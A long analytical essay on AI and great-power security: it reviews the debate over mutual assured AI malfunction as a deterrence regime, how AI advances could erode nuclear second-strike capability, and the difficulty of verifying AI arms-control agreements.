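A government might attack even though it knows that 70 per cent of its alarms are false. If sabotage always works, attacking after every alarm benefits the government on average when it values stopping a dangerous project at more than about 2.4 times the loss it would suffer from hitting a harmless one. A government that fears conquest would easily accept those odds. Mistaken covert interference would do a government less harm than a mistaken missile strike, so governments would use it on weaker evidence. A MAIM regime could therefore involve frequent low-level sabotage, much of it against ordinary projects.

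Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race causes such mistakes, not MAIM, because rivals racing towards superintelligence would misjudge each other under any policy. In their view, escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate, but MAIM would at least give states inspections and a known escalation ladder to limit the damage.

This reply is only partly convincing. No policy can remove all the uncertainty about a rival's algorithms, but policy does affect how a government acts on a wrong estimate. During the missile gap, the United States overestimated Soviet missile forces and responded by building more missiles, whereas a similar mistake under MAIM could lead to an attack.

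The reply works only if governments would attack even without a policy of sabotage. Mazarr sees little sign so far that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden strategic defeat, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to protect its nuclear monopoly. If governments would otherwise hold back, the policy would create some of the danger its supporters want to control. Inspections are the strongest part of the proposal, but rivals could adopt them without threatening each other's data centres.

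### Where is the red line?

Abecassis tests MAIM against a list of conditions for deterrence. The builder must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing a red line that the rival has clearly communicated and can monitor. The rival must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, and the threatened losses must exceed what the builder hopes to gain. The builder must take these losses and gains into account, though it need not be perfectly rational.

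Abecassis thinks MAIM's most serious weakness is its red line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AI systems that carry out research entirely on their own. Abecassis argues that little time may remain to act by then. Laboratories can also approach the line gradually, which is known as salami slicing. A laboratory might automate a little more of its research each month while keeping a few people to approve the results, and no single month's change would clearly justify an attack.

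An earlier red line also has problems. Developers can make progress towards autonomous research without aiming at it, because a model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research. They cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge the developers' progress and their models' abilities from a distance.

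Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a specific activity and that, under most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. Abecassis notes that others expect it to move too quickly for rivals to detect and respond. Nobody has yet observed a full recursion, so governments would have to choose their red line without knowing who is right.

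Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. Their examples include the unstated limit on cyberattacks against the United States and laws that rely on words such as "reasonable". They accept that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would not work, but they expect continuing talks to make the limits clearer. If talks failed, they argue, mild sabotage would warn a builder that it had gone too far. The IAPS analysis gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft but is still restrained by the risk.

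A red line can be imprecise, but the conduct it forbids is usually visible, and the uncertainty is about the response. Everyone notices when a power grid fails, and radar can show an aircraft crossing a border. With AI research, a rival may not even know whether the forbidden activity is taking place. Rival governments also have no court that can hear evidence from both sides before deciding what is reasonable.

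A vague limit is also easier to live with if you can stay well away from it. No country needs to attack foreign power grids as part of its normal business. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, so a cautious government would not know how much research it had to forbid. Ambiguity might deter a sudden dash for superintelligence, but it is less likely to stop gradual automation.

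Inspections could make the line clearer, and the 2025 paper suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The state could threaten unrelated targets until its rival agreed to inspections, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

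He would draw the line much earlier, at things that outsiders can count more easily, such as advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute. This would delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines and argue that the inspections they propose would help states enforce them.

### Would the threat outweigh the prize?

A state can deter an action by convincing its rival that the action will fail (denial) or by threatening to make the rival suffer for it (punishment). MAIM relies on denial at first, because the attacker threatens only the AI project.

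Abecassis doubts that sabotage can deny a state superintelligence for long. A developer whose training run fails can restart from an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, but both still made progress, at a slower pace. He had not yet seen even unrestricted attacks halt AI development in such an exercise, though he says his sample is limited.

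A calculation shows how effective the threat would have to be. Let V be what the builder expects to gain from dominance, C the cost of the project, and s the chance that sabotage stops it for good. Trying is then worth

(1 − s)V − C.

If V is 100 and C is 10, the builder will go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 90 per cent chance of success. If that chance is only 50 per cent, the rival would also have to threaten a punishment that cost the builder more than another 80 whenever sabotage stopped its project. That is almost as much as the builder hoped to gain. Carrying out such a threat would mean attacking much more than data centres, with a far higher risk of a wider war.

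*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND critique of MAIM, reaches a similar conclusion. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the paper points out that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may have little to lose by continuing.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined builder. The builder would have to divert money from research to protection. If rivals concentrated their threats on intelligence recursion, the builder might choose a less dangerous method. And if it refused inspections and fortified its data centres despite repeated warnings, its intentions would become clear.

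The first two effects are plausible, but they would slow the race without producing a stalemate. The last inference is weaker, because a state with no plan to dominate anyone would also want to protect its industry from sabotage. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues lists hardening and hiding AI facilities as ways to discourage an attack. Mazarr wants the United States to do both, and Frelinger and Mueller also favour greater resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Supporters of MAIM could mistake these precautions for signs of a bid for dominance.

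### What if nobody knows who did it?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, assess MAIM against seven features that they believe made nuclear deterrence work. They conclude that MAIM lacks clear red lines, visible threats, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether a strike would succeed and whether each side could keep control of its own technology. They add that attribution could become even harder if AI systems ran attacks with no clear human operator.

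Hendrycks and Khoja think this comparison applies the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to retaliate against, but MAIM threatens the project itself. A developer that expects someone to sabotage its project has a reason to stop, even if it never learns who did it.

That is a good answer about the builder's decision, but attribution still matters after an attack. The victim might blame the wrong country or mistake sabotage for an ordinary technical fault. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on red lines also assumes that mild sabotage can serve as a warning. An anonymous attack is a poor warning, because the victim may not know who objects or what it should stop doing. An attacker that identifies itself sends a clearer message but invites retaliation.

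Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country building advanced AI could deter its rivals from sabotaging the project. They note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat to show that ambiguity can deter, but if they are right, the threat could also deter China from sabotaging an American project. MAIM works only if the threat of sabotage is frightening enough to stop the builder and the saboteur is not too afraid of retaliation to carry it out.

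### Self-defence or coercion?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that a state may defend itself proportionately against it. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the danger, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

Whether sabotage counts as self-defence depends partly on whether the target was dangerous. In the false-alarm example, seven out of ten alarms point to harmless projects, whose owners would reasonably see an attack as aggression. Each government could sincerely believe it was defending itself against the other.

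Mazarr doubts that either side could carry out the larger threats. He and his RAND colleagues argue that without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory. They also warn that if both sides constantly looked for signs of a breakthrough, they could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The escalation ladder is meant to prevent this by keeping early attacks small, but it can work only if both sides agree on what counts as small. Oscar Delaney notes in the IAPS analysis that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack might look more serious to the victim than the attacker intended. A cyberattack meant to delay one training run could also disable computers that the armed forces use. The ladder would avoid some misunderstandings, especially if the two governments had discussed it beforehand,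 but the attacker still could not control the victim's response.

### Will it happen, and should it?

Much of this debate mixes a prediction with a recommendation. Delaney separates descriptive MAIM, the claim that sabotage will restrain a unilateral race, from normative MAIM, the claim that governments should try to bring this about. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China does the sabotage.

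He breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his own estimate for each. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that also happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three are true is

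0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25.

These numbers are personal judgements, but they show how much the prediction depends on each step. Even if each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about 50 per cent. The first two estimates alone imply a 42 per cent chance of sabotage that causes a serious delay. These odds make it hard to accept Hendrycks and Khoja's view that escalation is unavoidable without cooperation, but a 25 per cent chance is still too high for governments to ignore.

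Delaney thinks the recommendation depends on how people value different outcomes. A successful MAIM regime would lead to a long joint slowdown and a future shared between the United States and China. Without sabotage, the United States might race ahead alone. Sabotage could escalate into nuclear war.

Suppose an American values a safe future led by the United States at 1 and one shared with China at 0.8. Suppose also that a race has a 50 per cent chance of producing a superintelligence that people can control, and that a slowdown raises this to 80 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.5, and a slowdown without nuclear war is worth 0.64. If nuclear war and loss of control are both worth zero, MAIM is better than racing only if its chance of ending in nuclear war is below about 22 per cent. Someone who valued the shared future at only 0.6 would prefer to race even if MAIM carried no risk of war,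 because the slowdown would be worth 0.48.

People who disagree about these values will want different policies. Delaney suggests that a supporter of MAIM might leave data centres less protected, while a supporter of racing would harden them and threaten severe retaliation. He thinks both should support research into verification and AI safety.

### From threats to an agreement

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in no country's interest, even if powerful AI would bring a decisive advantage. They count preventive war among the dangers of racing. They regard cooperation as the main alternative and add that "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" could also help persuade a rival not to race. They endorse deterrence much more cautiously than Hendrycks and Khoja, who claim that MAIM is the best option available.

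According to the paper, supporters of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In its table, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

Now suppose that a state that races suffers an average loss from sabotage. If that loss is more than 1, a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one, as in a stag hunt. Only a loss greater than 2 would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against placing much weight on the exact numbers, and they reject the assumption that the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. But the example shows that a moderate threat may make an agreement possible without making it certain.

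The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the agreement first in its 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan is a proposal, not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends a deal among all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

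Such a deal would still need a way to handle cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Sabotage is one possible way to stop them. It would be more likely to work under an agreement, because both sides would already have accepted the red line and inspections could reduce false alarms. Sabotage might only delay a cheater, but a delay of several months could give the other side time to restart its own research and avoid falling decisively behind.

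## Could hidden AI advances undo nuclear deterrence?

Much of the case for restraint so far depends on nuclear weapons. They make an open attack on a rival's AI programme extremely dangerous, and Fearon expects them to protect even a country that loses the AI race. That protection would disappear if AI enabled one state to disarm the other, and a state that did not know about its rival's advance could not repair its defences in time.

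On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to take away a country's second strike. An attacker could find and destroy every weapon, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the victim launched. An attacker could combine these methods, so that its missile defences only had to stop the few missiles that survived.

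### Weapons that are easier to hit and to find

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or building a lot of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining hardening and hiding, which makes weapons more vulnerable to counterforce attacks (attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, not its cities). The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985. Better guidance had raised this to about 90 per cent by 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the number an attacker needs for a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo fell from 49 to two.

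Militaries have improved less at finding hidden weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press note that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved since then, but they accept that mobile forces are still hard to find.

AI could help analysts use what these sensors collect. Winter-Levy says the United States probably has more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and that pictures of Chinese launchers on parade could help train a program to recognise them. Even if the program could not locate a launcher exactly, it might greatly shrink the area an attacker had to search or bombard. At sea, AI might help find submarines by combining faint sounds, small magnetic disturbances and traces of their wakes.

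A government could make some of these advances secretly inside a data centre. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a preprint from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems that suit AI because their solutions are easy to check. In code-breaking, it estimates that a team of experts might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. Submarine detection seems a less convincing example, because a navy would eventually have to try a new method at sea, whereas a computer can check a code-breaking method by itself.

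### What a large AI lead could buy

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects much of the danger to come from lower costs. He writes that a disarming strike requires the attacker to keep the victim from launching on warning (firing its missiles before the attacking warheads land). The attacker must also destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, then stop any missiles that survive. Its leaders must overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which might be easier if accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

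Pimpale thinks these tasks are physically possible but have been too expensive. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading state might then be able to afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

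His measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million, the defender loses this contest when the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, but wins easily when the interceptor costs $100,000.

That example assumes a much bigger saving than the tenfold one Pimpale forecasts. A tenfold saving would cut the price of the $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the other side could still add cheap decoys. Even that saving is uncertain. The two American rocket companies Pimpale examines spend between about half and 70 per cent of their money on research and overheads. If AI did all of that work for free, their total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold saving would also require the cost of building and launching the rockets to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per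 cent. Pimpale does expect savings there, because the price of many parts reflects design and testing more than materials.

A state could not easily hide these projects either, because rivals would see thousands of satellites and interceptors going into orbit and could start to respond. The advances most likely to stay secret are in software, such as a better way to analyse data from existing sensors or a method of breaking into a rival's command network.

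### Why a small improvement can matter so much

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has the same independent chance, p, of destroying each one. The chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰. The last column assumes that the attacker's missile defences can stop up to three missiles.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no more than three survive |
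|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 98% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces each launcher's chance of survival from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and makes destroying all the launchers nearly 14,000 times as likely. If the attacker's misses came from not knowing where the launchers were, better software alone might produce this improvement, and a rival that counted only missiles and warheads would not notice the change.

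The same steep curve should worry the attacker. If it believes that p is 0.999 when it is really 0.99, it expects a 90 per cent chance of complete success but has only 37 per cent. Nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire arsenal, so the attacker would have trouble telling these two values apart. Tan's version of the attack threshold includes the cost of preparing and gives the prize that would justify a first strike:

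prize needed = (cost of preparing + chance of failure × loss from failure) ÷ chance of success.

Suppose an attacker loses 10 units of value by preparing and another 100 if it fails. To justify attacking, the prize must be worth about 22 units when the chance of success is 90 per cent, but about 200 when it is 37 per cent. An attacker that made this small mistake about p could therefore start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

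The table also assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently, which is wrong if they all rely on the same command system. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of blocking all orders to fire. The victim then has at least a 30 per cent chance of being unable to retaliate, even if p is only 0.90 and about ten launchers survive. In the extreme case, all 100 launchers share one weakness and survive or fail together. A 0.90 chance of destroying each launcher is then a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of them, and building another hundred with the same weakness would not help.

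A shared weakness can hurt the attacker too. For example, if the victim detects the attack early, it may fire all its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive.

### How hard is it to silence a government?

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on the strategic effect of cyber operations, and that AI will ease it. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and the hardest to assess from outside.

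The American command network includes more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. States use separate networks and different software so that one flaw does not disable everything. An intruder would probably need lasting access, which the defender might discover and mistake for the start of a war. The intruder also could not test its methods on the real network. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might be more useful for delaying retaliation while other weapons carried out the destruction.

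Even cutting a government off from its nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia reportedly still maintains it. An attacker would have to defeat these backups as well as the main command system.

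### Oceans, nets and decoys

Submarines are hard to find for physical reasons that AI cannot change. Seawater blocks most radar, the ocean distorts sound, and the area to search covers tens of millions of square miles. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. Pimpale expects laser satellites to find submarines as deep as 200 metres, but only in clear weather. A defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine would still face devastating retaliation. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

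Cold War history suggests that missile submarines may not stay safe permanently. American forces tracked Soviet submarines surprisingly well during parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. Lieber and Press write that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy says this advantage never made a fully disarming first strike possible, since the United States would also have had to destroy the Soviet Union's land-based missiles.

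A country can hide its mobile launchers under bridges and in tunnels, or move them at night. It can also cover roads with netting and build dummy launchers. These measures don't need advanced AI, so a country that had fallen behind in AI could still use them.

Missile defences must intercept a warhead travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, often surrounded by decoys that cost much less than an interceptor. According to Winter-Levy, Washington is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data that rivals are trying to hide or corrupt.

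All these countermeasures take time. According to the Los Alamos preprint, the first submarine of a new American class will take from 2020 to 2031 to build. A country could put up nets and dummy launchers much faster, but only if it realised it needed them. Lalwani accepts that a very sudden jump in AI could change the outlook for deterrence.

### AI as a fog-of-war machine

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI will help states hide as well as search. In RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), he and Marjory Blumenthal suggested that deception could be AI's "killer app". They thought that technologies of misdirection were winning, despite American planners' decades-old hope of seeing everything on the battlefield. Geist developed the argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. In Lonergan's summary, AI could work as a "fog of war machine" that prevents a reliable disarming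 strike and lets nuclear deterrence hold.

Geist also co-wrote a RAND report on future warfare with six others (Heitzenrater, Frelinger et al., 2026). ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how the report's fog-of-war machines would work. The software would direct swarms of decoys, move real forces when no satellite was overhead and generate false radio traffic. Sometimes it would reveal a real unit to make the enemy less sure of what it was seeing.

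Decoys could overwhelm a good detection system. Suppose an attacker's AI recognises 99 per cent of real launchers but mistakes 10 per cent of decoys for real ones. Against 100 launchers and 900 decoys, it picks out 99 real targets and 90 false ones on average. If the defender builds 9,900 decoys, the false targets rise to 990, and the attacker may run out of weapons. In both cases the AI has only a 37 per cent chance of recognising all 100 launchers. The attacker could raise that chance by setting the AI to accept weaker evidence, but it would then pick out more decoys.

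According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report also argues that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Computers often find good approximate answers to such problems, so this argument is not decisive. The report's stronger argument is that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have, and a careful hider can keep much information from it.

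The war in Ukraine offers some practical evidence about decoys. Both armies use large numbers of them, copying the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment, to make the enemy waste ammunition, according to the Modern War Institute essay. But a decoy there may only have to work for a few hours, while dummy nuclear launchers would have to fool a rival that could photograph them for years and compare the pictures.

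Geist's argument about finding weapons is persuasive, but deception could still make a crisis more dangerous. The essay warns that AI could imitate senior officials in a country's nuclear chain of command or feed false data into its detection systems. A state might keep its launchers safe and still mistake a fake attack for a real one. Geist writes that it is "far from obvious" what a world dominated by deception would mean for stability.

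### Conceal or reveal?

A government that discovered how to track its rival's submarines would have to decide whether to reveal the discovery. Keeping it secret could help the government in a war but could not deter the rival from starting one, while revealing it would prompt the rival to look for a countermeasure.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that whether a state should reveal a capability depends on how unique it is and how the rival is likely to respond. A state can more safely reveal a capability if it has other ways to do the same job or if the rival would struggle to counter it quickly. Otherwise, the state has more reason to conceal it.

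American submarine tracking shows how a state can lose an advantage when its secrets get out. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began spying for Moscow in the late 1960s, and his information probably helped the Soviets understand how vulnerable their submarines were. They later designed and built much quieter ones, but this took years, so the American advantage did not disappear at once.

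A secret way into a command network could lose its value much faster, because the victim might fix the flaw within days of learning about it. Green and Long's reasoning therefore implies that states should be especially reluctant to reveal such access. Rivals would then have to guess whether it existed. A state could hint at having it without giving details, but that wouldn't settle the question because a state without access could make the same hint.

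The choice also affects crisis stability. A government with a secret advantage that it expects to lose soon may feel pressure to use it during a crisis. If the rival suspects this, it has a reason to act first.

### Reacting to an advance that may not exist

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the mere impression that a rival can find its opponent's nuclear forces could undermine mutual assured destruction. Such impressions will be hard to correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about how it changes the balance of power.

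Suppose the country with 100 launchers wants an average of ten to survive. If p is 0.90, it already has enough. If it fears that a secret advance has raised p to 0.99, it will want 1,000. But if p is still 0.90, an average of 100 of the 1,000 would survive an attack, ten times as many as it wanted. Its rival would see only the build-up and might conclude that the country was preparing for more than retaliation.

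Fear of better counterforce also complicates arms control. Lieber and Press argue that cutting nuclear arsenals could be destabilising because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy. For example, if an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, cutting 100 launchers to 50 would raise the chance that none survived from 37 to 61 per cent. They also consider arms racing nearly inevitable, since the sensors and precise weapons that modern armies want for conventional war can also help attack nuclear forces. A rival might not believe that a state was buying them only for conventional use.

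A cheaper response is to keep missiles on higher alert and launch them on warning of an attack. This protects weapons that could not survive the attack, but it leaves very little time to check whether the warning is real. A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and Pimpale notes that one fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Leaders who feared that AI had made their missiles vulnerable would have a stronger reason to believe a false alarm.

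A government could also let others order a launch if an attack killed its leaders, or make part of the process automatic. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Some American analysts want the United States to build an AI-enabled version of Perimeter. Such arrangements make it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation by striking a few leaders or communication links, but they increase the chance that a technical fault or a mistaken commander starts a war.

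AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that any government is unlikely to let a machine decide to launch, because there is little relevant data for training such a system and an enemy could try to trick it. The article's greater concern is that arms racing, miscalculation or the speed of machines could lead people to choose war. That seems the more likely danger, because a frightened government can raise its alert level without giving AI any authority over its weapons.

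The commentary by the Institute for Law & AI presents this as a dilemma for anyone racing to build AGI. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, other countries will take serious risks to keep their ability to retaliate, possibly before anyone knows whether the threat is real.

### Russian and Chinese ideas of deterrence

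Rivals may also misunderstand each other because they use the word "deterrence" differently. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, explains that the Russian term for strategic deterrence is closer to "strategic restraining". It covers active measures to hold an enemy back in both peace and war, including conventional weapons, diplomacy and information campaigns. Western governments usually think of deterrence as a threat to respond if an enemy attacks.

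Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also calls for keeping enemies uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Zatsepina fears that AI systems built on one side's assumptions will misread the other's signals, though her argument is conceptual and she doesn't claim to know how Russia's nuclear forces actually use AI. A Western system might, for example, report that Russia was preparing to attack when Moscow had moved its missiles only to pressure NATO. Officials would find such a mistake harder to catch if the system gave a confident answer without explaining its reasoning.

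Chinese military writers use the word *weishe* both for deterring an enemy and for compelling it to do something. Western analysts could therefore mistake a Chinese attempt at coercion for a purely defensive warning, or the reverse. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but its traditional reliance on a small, hidden force makes it sensitive to advances in American sensors.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals linked to China's armed forces. Many were about using AI to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The articles discussed poor data, hacking and officers who did not understand AI, but contained little about escalation or AI acting outside human control.

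Wang and colleagues call this a potential blind spot, though they warn that academic articles may not reflect what the armed forces do. Chinese officials might also discuss escalation in classified papers. The public writing still gives American planners some reason for concern. According to the Modern War Institute essay, Chinese analysts have suggested using large groups of underwater drones to track American missile submarines through narrow sea passages. American planners could treat such an article as evidence of a secret programme, even if it was only a proposal.

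### The 2024 statement on human control

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, said the United States would never let AI decide to use nuclear weapons, and urged Russia and China to promise the same. At a meeting in Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of the statement. Some Russian defence experts have said AI should analyse the situation while officials make the final decision, but Zatsepina notes that Russians still debate how much of their early-warning and command systems to automate.

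The US–China statement was a political commitment with no means of verification. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The promise was easy for the US and China to make partly because neither government is likely to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without permission.

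The American and Chinese promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons still has some value. A president who feared that China would respond to better American sensors by giving a computer control of its missiles can at least point to China's public commitment. But a human can make the final decision while relying on AI for the warning, the target list and the estimate of how many weapons will survive. The promise also doesn't limit the use of AI to search for the other side's submarines or break into its command network. Both governments can keep the promise and still fear that the other has secretly found a way to disarm them.

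## What could rivals reveal without giving away their advantage?

The United States and China promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons but set up no way to check that either side does so. Most promises about AI have the same problem, because a state that lets a rival check its AI work may also show the rival what to steal or where to attack.

### Why inspections can be dangerous

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom agree to arm less, even when all of them would save money, because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheats, but that much monitoring may expose an honest state to attack. If no level of monitoring can catch cheats without creating this danger, the states will not reach a deal, even if both want one.

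For example, using invented numbers, suppose a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if caught. It will keep its word if the chance of detection is at least one in three. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 15 to each state, but that inspectors might learn something that allows an attack or a theft in which the inspected state would lose 50. It will accept inspections only if the chance of such a leak is below 30 per cent.

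| Inspections | Large missiles: chance of catching a cheat | Large missiles: chance of a harmful leak | AI research: chance of catching a cheat | AI research: chance of a harmful leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Intrusive | 90% | 25% | 60% | 60% |

Moderate or intrusive inspections could support a missile agreement. For AI research, light and moderate inspections catch too little cheating and intrusive ones reveal too much, so no agreement is possible until someone finds a way to detect cheating while revealing less.

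Coe and Vaynman test their argument on the Cold War, the arms competition between the world wars, and Iraq after 1991. Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors, since American intelligence reportedly used UN inspections in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have extended this work to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. AI is deeply built into both, and its two uses are hard to tell apart. The same chips serve both, so inspectors looking for military work would also have to examine much civilian work and companies' commercial secrets.

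The trade-off is more severe for some parts of AI than for others, though. Rivals can already find the largest data centres from space, so a state that confirms how many chips are inside tells an attacker little new. A trained model is much more sensitive because, unlike a missile, it is a set of files, and an inspector who managed to copy them would have the capability itself.

### Counting chips and building limits into them

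An agreed register of chips would give each side an upper bound on the other's compute, and regular updates would show how fast that compute was growing. The register would not cover algorithms, so it would not have prevented the surprise over DeepSeek-R1.

Congress is considering a narrower measure. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026), an article from Hong Kong, reports that Dario Amodei has urged it to pass a bill requiring location checks on exported advanced chips. These checks could cover a lot of hardware. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American chips will still supply about 65 per cent of China's AI compute at the end of 2027, nearly half of it rented abroad. But the checks would inform only Washington, and they would do little to reassure Beijing because it would learn nothing about American laboratories.

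A more ambitious idea is to attach a security processor to each AI chip, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. The processor could provide verifiable information about what the chip had done and enforce limits on the chip's later use. In principle, a state could then show that it had followed an agreed rule about training without letting foreigners read its software.

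Each side would first have to trust the processor. A country might suspect that the other had hidden a weakness in the design, and Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency did this to two encryption standards. They suggest fitting each chip with two security processors, one made by each bloc, and having the chip work only if both agree. A weakness planted in one would then be useless without a matching one in the other. The blocs could also put one tamper-resistant case inside another. Aarne and Petrie say this duplication might, for example, raise security costs from 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent.

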